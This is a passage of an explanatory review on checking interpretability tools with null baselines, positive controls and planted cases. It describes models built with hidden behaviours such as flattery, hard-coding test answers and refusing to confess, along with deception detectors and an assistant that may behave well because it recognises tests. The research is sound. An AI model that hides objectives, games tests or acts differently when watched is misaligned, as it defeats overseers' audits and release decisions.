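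In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before any training, and two versions with re-randomised weights, one of which kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input). As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

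They scored 100 latents per SAE by automated interpretation. A language model was given a machine-written label for each latent and judged whether the tokens highlighted in other texts were ones that activate it. In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores, especially in the larger models, while the noise control scored near chance. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found learned concepts, because SAEs trained on random networks, which had learned nothing, often scored about as high.

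Heap and colleagues found that the latents themselves differed in how widely their activation spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. In random networks it stayed low, meaning that many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Such latents are easy to label, which probably explains much of their high score. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve or even amplify, and they say that SAEs may still learn meaningful features from trained models. They first titled the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and later changed the title to place the fault in the metrics.

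According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, researchers had a similar reaction, accepting the results but attributing them partly to the automated scoring. Gerasimov and colleagues later also found high interpretation scores for SAEs on a random GPT-2, but those SAEs had no latents that recurred across seeds. Recurrence therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which the interpretation score did not do.

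### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues propose a p-value that compares the real model's score with scores from many randomised models. They tried it on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. On film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still carry information about grammar, because much of that information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison therefore measures how much the trained layers add.

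In the third task, probes on Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.45, which random layers reduced to about 0.38. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random version. The trained layers had learned something about geography, but comparing them with guessing would have overstated how much, because much of the information was already in the embeddings.

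Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network a low bar. They propose that researchers treat any explanation as an estimate inferred from limited data, in the way a poll estimates support for a candidate. The researcher specifies which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to score its errors. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its average error,

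*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(the model's true answer to *q*, the answer *e* predicts),

where *D* measures the gap between the two answers. A question might be what the model would output if someone ablated a certain component. For the test-awareness probe, the questions would be whether the assistant has recognised each conversation as a test, the explanations would be linear directions at layer 20, and *D* would count wrong answers. Researchers can only estimate *L* from a sample, so they should report its uncertainty and name the alternatives they tested. If several explanations fit equally well, as incompatible circuits can, they should report all of them.

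In the test-awareness case, the developer can calculate *L* only against labels recording where each prompt came from, not against what the assistant recognised. Méloux and colleagues list this mismatch between the measured quantity and the claim as a separate failure, alongside estimation error, poor fit and multiple explanations that fit the data equally well. Their framework lets researchers choose questions that favour a preferred explanation if they disclose the choice.

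The objection that these checks take too much compute is weaker, because shuffling labels or randomly rotating the activations at one layer doesn't require retraining the model. Twenty null versions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Running an SAE on an untrained network shows what it finds when the model has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an SAE scores when parts of the SAE itself have learned little or nothing. The researchers first tested ordinary SAEs on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer.

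The true features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a matching target of 20 active at a time. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features (297 of 3,200 for BatchTopK).

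TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, was the exception. On a second synthetic benchmark, with correlated features, true features had an average similarity of 0.64 to their nearest TopK latents, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other architectures at the same setting. TopK's success suggests that the task was not impossible.

The low recovery rate understates how much the other SAEs captured. They recovered almost exclusively the most common features, and the most common 9 percent of features account for about 60 percent of all feature activations in that data. But frequency cannot explain the results in the test where every feature was equally common. BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67 percent of the variance there, although each recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well using components that don't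 match the true features.

For the tests on real activations, the main model was Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps every direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns.
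- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random start is at least 0.8. The encoder learns freely.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps the patterns that activate each latent random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four kinds of score. Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs the model's activations. Automated interpretation measures how accurately a language model can predict which texts activate a latent from that latent's label. Sparse probing picks the latents that best separate examples of a concept, such as positive sentiment, and fits a probe to them. Causal editing swaps latent values between inputs to change one fact while preserving others, for example so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

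The table gives the results for BatchTopK at layer 12, with about 160 of the 73,728 latents active at a time.

| Score | Fully trained | Frozen Decoder | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.90 | no average given | 0.88 | about 30 percent of latents above 0.7 |
| Sparse probing, best latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
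| Sparse probing, best five | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretation (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder and the other two from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, though the body of the paper gives the latter's interpretation score as 0.88. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on all three tasks. The Frozen Decoder is far behind on editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder on probing with five latents.

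Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, with three seeds per version. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, a nonsignificant gap is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

### Is the metric weak, or the SAE empty?

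When a baseline matches a trained SAE, either the SAE learned little of value or the metric cannot detect what it learned. In several cases, the details of the baselines favour the second explanation.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is only partly random. Each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, so training can make it 0.8 times that start plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction. Training can therefore determine up to 36 percent of the direction's squared length. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that a given true feature has a similarity of at least 0.8 to any latent's random start. But training can give a latent a similarity of about 0.6 to a feature, while a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02.

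Even a small amount of learning in the decoder seems to have made a large difference to editing. Korznikov and colleagues tightened the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, which left 36, 19 and 10 percent of the squared length free. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and then 0.68. They describe the score as largely stable, but the Frozen Decoder, with the same type of random start and nothing free, scored only 0.56.

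Probing shows no such pattern, with scores of 0.66, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.67 for the same four versions. This is unsurprising, because the probe uses latent strengths, which the encoder computes, and the encoder was trainable in all four. The Frozen Encoder is a better null for probing. Its best latent scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for a trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high scores of their baselines to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. The trained SAE still beats the null, but only by 0.08, so its score is much less impressive than its 0.22 lead over guessing suggests.

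The editing metric averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one Frozen Decoder explained none of the variance and its probes performed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. This near-match is weak evidence about what SAEs learn, because the trained SAE did barely better than one that had failed completely. The match at layer 12 of Gemma is more informative, since both versions scored well above 0.5.

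The paper's abstract concludes that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms. Its discussion more cautiously presents the findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The evidence better supports the cautious reading, because trained SAEs reconstruct activations better than every baseline, and other tests, such as whether latents recur across seeds, distinguish trained networks from random ones. The synthetic results are harder to dismiss, but they concern artificial data with independent features. The study does undermine the common practice of citing high interpretation, probing or editing scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's own features.

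Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE, on the same data and with several seeds, and comparing the new SAE with them on each metric separately. Some researchers already use similar controls. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), for instance, includes five SAEs with random decoders alongside five ordinary ones.

### Choosing a null

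A useful null removes the one thing the claim depends on and keeps as much else as possible. Random guessing removes nearly everything, so almost any method beats it. In the place-name test, the right null depends on the claim. If the claim is that the layers of Pythia-160m add geographic information, the null should keep the trained embeddings. If the claim is only that the activations contain geographic information, whatever its source, that null is too strict because it keeps some of that information.

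*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a well-chosen null. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To build the null, the researchers shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which kept the link between position and success but removed any other link between activations and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this null, by an average AUROC margin of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

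The same approach can produce a null that no probe could beat. Suppose all 500 of the developer's old safety tests look like exams and none of the 500 user conversations do. Shuffling labels within each layout would then change nothing, and the null would reach the same AUROC of 0.96 as the probe. The developer could not tell from these prompts whether the probe reads only layout. The new prompts on the claim sheet can test this, because they reverse the usual layout and a probe that relied on it would fail. The shuffle would also work if the developer had both tests and user requests in each layout.

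Researchers should use the strongest version of their chosen null. When Korznikov and colleagues drew the Frozen Decoder's directions to match the spread of real activations, it explained 57 percent of the variance, compared with 43 percent for directions drawn evenly from all of space. A team that tried only the evenly drawn directions would have overstated the benefit of training. It also helps to know what score an ideal SAE would get. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes one built from the true features, along with deliberately damaged SAEs. Even a carefully chosen null can stop discriminating under some conditions, as the random directions did in Reblitz-Richardson's test at the token before the reply. Researchers can detect this only by trying the instrument on cases where they know the answer.

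## Checking the measure where the answer is known

A positive control is a case in which researchers know the property is present, so a working instrument has to detect it. If the instrument misses the property there, its failure to find the property elsewhere isn't evidence of absence. Positive controls therefore complement null baselines, which guard against false findings.

The control has to run at the same layer and token as the measurement, because an instrument can work in one place and fail in another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows this in two Pythia models. Its test measures whether removing a direction damages a model's prediction of one concept's word more than its other predictions. As a positive control, the researchers removed the direction to which that word's score is most sensitive. The test detected this removal every time at layer 8 of Pythia-160m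 and 79 percent of the time at layer 4. In Pythia-410m, the rates were 55 percent at layer 16 and 7 percent at layer 8. A team that had run the control only at layer 8 of Pythia-160m could have mistaken almost any negative result at layer 8 of Pythia-410m for a real absence.

The 7 percent has a second explanation, though. At that layer, removing the direction damaged the prediction of the concept's word less than other predictions in 93 percent of cases, so the layer did not provide a case where the answer was known. The researchers relied on the control only in Pythia-160m, where this never happened.

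The easiest positive control is a simulation, which doesn't require a model. Before taking measurements, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulated each headline statistic twice, once with no effect and once with a planted effect of known size. One check was whether the statistic rose with the planted effect, because a statistic that doesn't can at most detect an effect, not measure it. The simulations also showed that a ratio became uninformative whenever its denominator might be zero, so the paper required a check on the denominator before reporting any ratio.

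### When a position is too narrow to test

The moral-content test that Reblitz-Richardson ran on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct failed at the token before the reply because activations there have little room to vary. The participation ratio measures that room:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use. The λ values are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, and each is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Four equal eigenvalues give a ratio of 4. Eigenvalues of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 12² / 84, or about 1.7, because one direction has most of the variance.

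At OLMo's last token before the reply, the ratio was 14.7, compared with about 40 for activations averaged over the request. In three other models, the ratio at the equivalent token ranged from roughly 9 to 13. In a space of *d* evenly used dimensions, a random direction has a projection of about √(3/*d*) onto the group of moral directions, which spans three dimensions. That projection is 0.03 for *d* = 4,096 but 0.45 for *d* = 14.7. The known moral directions' scores of 0.40 to 0.47 were therefore no better than chance, and a low score for any other direction at this token would have been uninformative.

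A low participation ratio is only a warning that the instrument may not work at a token position. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has a ratio of 12.8 at its equivalent token, yet its known moral directions scored 0.53 against 0.48 for the null. Using the ratio alone would have ruled out a position where the instrument worked, so the decision has to be based on the positive control.

For narrow positions, Reblitz-Richardson recommends instead measuring the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgement. On OLMo this was about 0.10, while the 95th percentile for random pairs was 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low value as active separation. But roughly a third of random pairs in a space this narrow would score that low, so the result is evidence only that the two directions are not unusually similar.

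### Five other faults and a protocol

The table gives the cause of each remaining fault on Reblitz-Richardson's list and the result after correction.

| Misleading result | Cause | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| One entry held 32 percent of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's activations and seemed to contaminate every measurement | The figure came from the request's tokens, not the token under test | The token before the reply was free of the outlier |
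| Random directions reached 0.92 on the moral-content test in Qwen2.5-7B | One entry held 59 percent of the variance, so nearly all random directions pointed along it | Rescaling the entries raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 |
| The contributions of OLMo's components to refusal added up to 3.05 times the true total | The calculation skipped a normalisation step | The contributions added up to 0.9999 of the total |
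| Inserting reasoning in favour of compliance reversed none of seven refusals in GPT-OSS-20B | The test used only requests the model already refused as firmly as it could | A graded series of stronger insertions reversed six of ten |
| At layer 16, Llama was far easier to push towards refusal than away from it, unlike OLMo, with a gap of 1.03 between the models | Llama had already settled its decision by that layer | The gap was 0.26 at layer 12 |

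Reblitz-Richardson condenses these lessons into four steps. The first is to place every reading on a scale from a matched null to a positive control. The second is to check a chaotic result against another outcome that the same intervention should change. In Llama, patching in harmful or harmless content changed refusal erratically but changed the model's moral judgement consistently, so the patch worked. Refusal had no room to rise because the model was already refusing 83 to 100 percent of the prompts.

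The third step is to calculate the smallest effect an experiment could detect before running it. In the Llama case, saved data gave an interval from −2.3 to 4.9 for the ratio of interest, and no feasible sample would have narrowed it enough. The fourth step is for researchers making claims about what information a decision uses, who should state whether they measured before or after the layer at which the decision becomes fixed.

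It is hard to say how well the protocol works, because it comes from a single research programme and the list contains only faults that somebody caught. An earlier paper by Reblitz-Richardson also had an exaggerated result in its abstract. A re-reading of the results exposed the exaggeration after publication, and Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that the protocol would have caught it beforehand.

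### Synthetic activations

Researchers who want known answers in quantity can generate the activations themselves. Korznikov and colleagues did this with independent features, but concepts in language tend to occur together and to nest inside one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built those properties into a larger artificial dataset. They fixed 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions as the true features and generated each activation in four steps:

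1. Draw one random number per feature, with correlations between them, and switch on each feature whose number passes a threshold. The threshold determines how common the feature is.
2. Switch off any feature whose parent is off. A "golden retriever" feature, for example, can be active only when "dog" is.
3. Where several children of the same parent are on, keep one at random.
4. Give each remaining feature a random strength and add up the directions, weighted by strength. About 34 features are active at a time.

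Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each and treated each latent as a detector of the true feature nearest to it. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected. A perfect detector scores 1. The best type, the Matryoshka SAE, peaked at about 0.88, while supervised probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had the advantage of training on labels, but their score shows that the activations contained the information in a linear form that the SAEs only partly recovered.

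Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but detected features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, which made the features overlap more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. On a real model, where nobody knows the true features, the increase in explained variance would have looked like an improvement.

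Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower bound. SAEs are designed on the assumption that concepts are directions, so an SAE that fails on data built to satisfy that assumption is unlikely to succeed on a real model. This argument holds only if the artificial data are no harder than real activations in other respects, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate. Still, the benchmark reproduces several patterns already seen in language models, including the gap between SAEs and supervised probes, so the failures are less likely to be specific to the artificial data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses the same data to check other SAE metrics.

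### Networks that run a known algorithm

For circuits, the known answer has to be an algorithm. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short human-readable program directly into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know what every component does. But most weights and activations in these networks are zero, and no two features share a dimension, so a tool could succeed on them and fail on trained networks.

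Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more natural networks to run the same kind of program. They assigned each component of a compiled network to a component of a new one, patched activations from one input into a run on another in both networks at once, and penalised the new network whenever the two outputs differed. An earlier method used only this penalty, so its networks could pass while unassigned components did part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty that applies whenever patching an unassigned component changes the output. The resulting collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2 small.

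They then tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks. ACDC tests which connections matter by intervening on them, while Subnetwork Probing learns which components can be masked. Earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. On these networks, where the circuits are known, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74 percent of the time. A third method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

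ACDC's lead may come partly from how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They trained each one until it matched its program perfectly, which seems to have left very small gradients, and Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients. The known answers also depend somewhat on the type of ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of patching them, components outside the official circuits also affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

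Training can also fail to produce the intended algorithm. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 programs to the collection. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. Without the test on new inputs, most of the "known" answers would have been wrong. The remaining eight may be the programs that networks learn most easily.

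### Models with a planted secret

Compiled programs are far simpler than the models safety evaluators worry about, so researchers also train a secret into a full language model and have investigators look for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. People cannot replay such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator.

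The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour was trained in two ways, on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. The models were also trained not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

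With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0 percent without using the model's internals, by having a second model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that use internals, such as SAEs and steering (adding a direction to the activations), did less well. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the five internals tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They changed the rate by about one point on the corresponding conversation-trained models, and lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger training.

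An agent can miss a hidden behaviour in this game even when its tool has surfaced relevant evidence. One hidden behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE tool surfaced closely related latents, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The benchmark measures a tool together with its user, and a more capable agent might get more from the same tool. Comparing the tool's raw output with the planted behaviour is a cleaner positive control for an internals measurement. Sheshadri and colleagues used such comparisons while developing their tools, and found that tools that did well on them did not always help the agent.

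### When nobody can label the positive cases

A positive control requires knowing which cases are positive. That is easy for a compiled program, but for deception it is often impossible at present, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). They want to detect strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. Many published examples of lying models may not fit that definition.

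A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be acting on reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead. To call the behaviour strategic, researchers would need evidence that it depends on what the model believes about Alice. Role-play is also ambiguous. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, that cast it as a Secret Service agent concealing a security breach from the President. Gemini denied the breach but wrote the scene like fiction, describing its posture and steady voice. MASK would label the answer dishonest, though the model may not have been trying to fool anyone.

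Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to that identity so persistently that they think the prompt had changed its belief. If so, Gemini was being honest when it falsely said it was Qwen.

Replacing "deceptive" with "knowingly false" makes examples easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. They can take labels from the model's written reasoning when it states an intent to deceive. Every positive case then contains such a statement, however, so a detector of deception and a detector of talk about deception would score the same.

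Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a lie as an answer that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and tested earlier probes on them. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of these probes and a new one.

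| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the persona's prompt | Wrong answer obeys an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the first column, the prompt alone reveals the label, because every false answer follows a persona prompt. When both answers follow the same persona prompt, that clue is gone, and two of the earlier probes fell below chance. In the last column, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this test, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. The exception scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards on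 other tests.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on examples with instructions to give a wrong answer, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its 0.976 on personas is better evidence, because its training data included no personas. However, on Gemma 4 the Did-You-Lie probe scored nearly perfectly on all three of the paper's tests for misleading cues but only 0.171 on personas, so at least one such cue probably remains unidentified.

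The scores in the second column also depend entirely on how honesty is defined. If an answer counted as honest when it matched the persona's beliefs, every label would flip and each AUROC would become one minus its present value. Did-You-Lie would rise from 0.328 to 0.672 and the new probe would fall from 0.976 to 0.024, with no change to either probe or the model. Von Klinski and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that users see the same falsehood whatever produced it. That is a good reason to want a detector for falsehoods, but a high score on these labels is not evidence that a probe detects strategic deception.

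### Whether success on planted cases carries over

The main objection to planted cases is that they may be easier than natural ones, or different in kind. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence for this objection in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They took 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes, and subtracted the original models' activations from the trained models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference pointed to the training material. An agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the models, compared with 39 percent for the best agent that could only chat with the models.

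Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no such trace. A tool that finds planted secrets may therefore be detecting signs of narrow training, which would be absent if the model had acquired the behaviour naturally. Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduces the problem. When the mix was half unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training, though some models also learned the false facts less strongly.

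In *AuditBench*, internals tools performed poorly on many of the models, even though all of them had narrow training. Ordinary chat made up half of the data for the conversation-trained models, which may have hidden the traces. The tools also didn't compare each model with the original. Planted cases evidently range from very easy to quite hard, so passing on one kind is weak evidence that a measure will pass on the others.

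Natural cases with known answers are rare, but *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) describes some in Chinese models that censor political topics. For example, Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge. The researchers trained probes on 306 pairs of prompts that instruct a model to be accurate or inaccurate about unrelated facts, then applied them to the censored answers. On the smaller of two Qwen3 models, the probes did about as well as asking the model to judge its own answers, and on the larger one they did worse.

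That is real evidence of transfer, with two qualifications. Casademunt and colleagues chose the probe's layer and wording partly by its performance on ten censored questions, separate from the 90 test questions. They also left out ambiguous answers, which probably made the task easier. Other methods transferred badly. Having the model write the user's next message had exposed secrets planted in models, and a version of this method was the second-best tool in *AuditBench*, but on Qwen3 it made answers less honest than in ordinary chat. SAEs had also helped uncover planted objectives, but here most of their latents just reflected the words in the text. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that lie detectors often fail when moved from one type of lie to another, particularly if the transcript alone does not reveal the lie.

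Success on a planted case is therefore a minimum requirement. Failure is more informative, unless the case is unusually hard or the way it was built puts the method at a disadvantage, as the small gradients in *InterpBench* may have done. A developer can reduce both risks by using cases built in several different ways.

### A known case for the test-awareness probe

The developer's probe gave a low reading of 6 percent, so the result needs a positive control at layer 20, on the last token before the reply. The developer could rerun the 400 conversations with an added opening sentence telling the assistant it is in a safety test. A matching set would instead mention a safety test that ended last week. A probe that responds only to vocabulary would flag both sets.

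Suppose the probe flags 45 percent of the announced tests. It is unlikely to do better on tests that the assistant has to recognise for itself. If it also raises no false alarms, the true rate in the original conversations would be at least 0.06 / 0.45, or about 13 percent. That is above the developer's limit of 10 percent, so the assistant's good behaviour would no longer count in favour of release.

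If the probe instead flags nearly all the announced tests and few of the matching set, it can detect test awareness when someone has announced the test. The original 400 conversations are a harder case because they contained no announcement. The developer can approach that case by weakening the announcement in stages, down to a suggestive file name, and recording the stage at which the probe stops flagging the tests. At each stage, the developer would have to ask the assistant, in a separate run, whether it thinks it is being tested, because a conversation is a positive case only if the assistant noticed the hint.

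## Testing cause and ruling out rival explanations

A probe can pass both null tests and known-answer tests and still read information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change part of the computation and see how the model's behaviour changes. That part is necessary if the behaviour weakens without it, sufficient if it can produce the behaviour on its own, and specific if changing it leaves other behaviours intact.

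### Three tests on one pair of prompts

Suppose the developer suspects that a group of attention heads carries test awareness into the assistant's decision to refuse a request. One prompt makes a borderline request and announces a safety test. A control prompt makes the same request but mentions a test that ended last week. The metric *F* is the logit for the first word of a refusal minus the logit for the first word of an acceptance, where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the usual formula for the effect of patching a component *k*:

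Δ(*k*) = *F*(control run with *k*'s activation from the other prompt) − *F*(control run).

Suppose *F* is 3.0 on the announced test and 1.0 on the control. Copying the heads' activations from the test into the control run raises *F* to 2.2, so Δ is 1.2, or 60 percent of the gap between the prompts, which is evidence of sufficiency. To test necessity, the developer runs the announced test with the heads' activations overwritten by those from the control. If *F* falls to 1.4, overwriting them has removed 80 percent of the gap. To test specificity, the developer overwrites the same heads' activations in the same way on other inputs. If this also weakens refusals of plainly harmful requests that mention no test, the heads probably contribute to refusal in general.

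A component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, as when either of two components can do the job alone. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports both properties for 16 small circuits, each predicting one word of a simple story. With 20 neurons per circuit, 14 of the 16 reproduced the model's prediction almost fully, but ablating the circuit cut the word's probability at least fivefold in only 11. In one case, ablating 11 random neurons changed almost nothing, so the circuits mattered. For some words, though, a second pathway supported the same prediction.

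Backup components can even become active because of the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this by ablating a set of heads *S* twice, the second time holding a suspected backup *u* fixed so that it cannot respond:

repair(*u*) = score with *S* ablated − score with *S* ablated and *u* frozen.

If a task score falls from 3.0 to 2.4 when *S* is ablated, but to 1.1 when *u* is also frozen, the backup was compensating for a loss of 1.3. The paper's method for predicting which heads make such repairs got the direction of the measured repair right in 11 of 12 held-out cases. Sharkey and colleagues note that automated circuit searches have trouble with backups and with components that work against the behaviour. An ablation that changes little is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the ablated part.

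### Interventions that create their own effect

Positive results can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that distributed alignment search, which chooses the part of an activation to patch, can find a direction that affects the model's output only because of the patch.

Patching a direction changes the output only if the direction differs between the two prompts and influences later computation. A direction can meet both conditions by mixing two unrelated ones: a disconnected direction, which differs between the prompts but has no effect downstream, and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but stays constant in normal use. Patching along the mixture uses the difference in the disconnected direction to push the activation along the dormant one.

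Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries *x* to the output. With an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1). Patching from an input of 5 along the direction that weights the first two units equally changes them to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as a researcher would expect, although the third unit has not changed.

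They then found the effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. They searched for a direction that encodes which of two names came first, looking in the residual stream and in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged unimportant.

| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
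| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of 100 percent would mean that the model favored neither name on average. Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, but removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect, so Makelov and colleagues treat it as a success.

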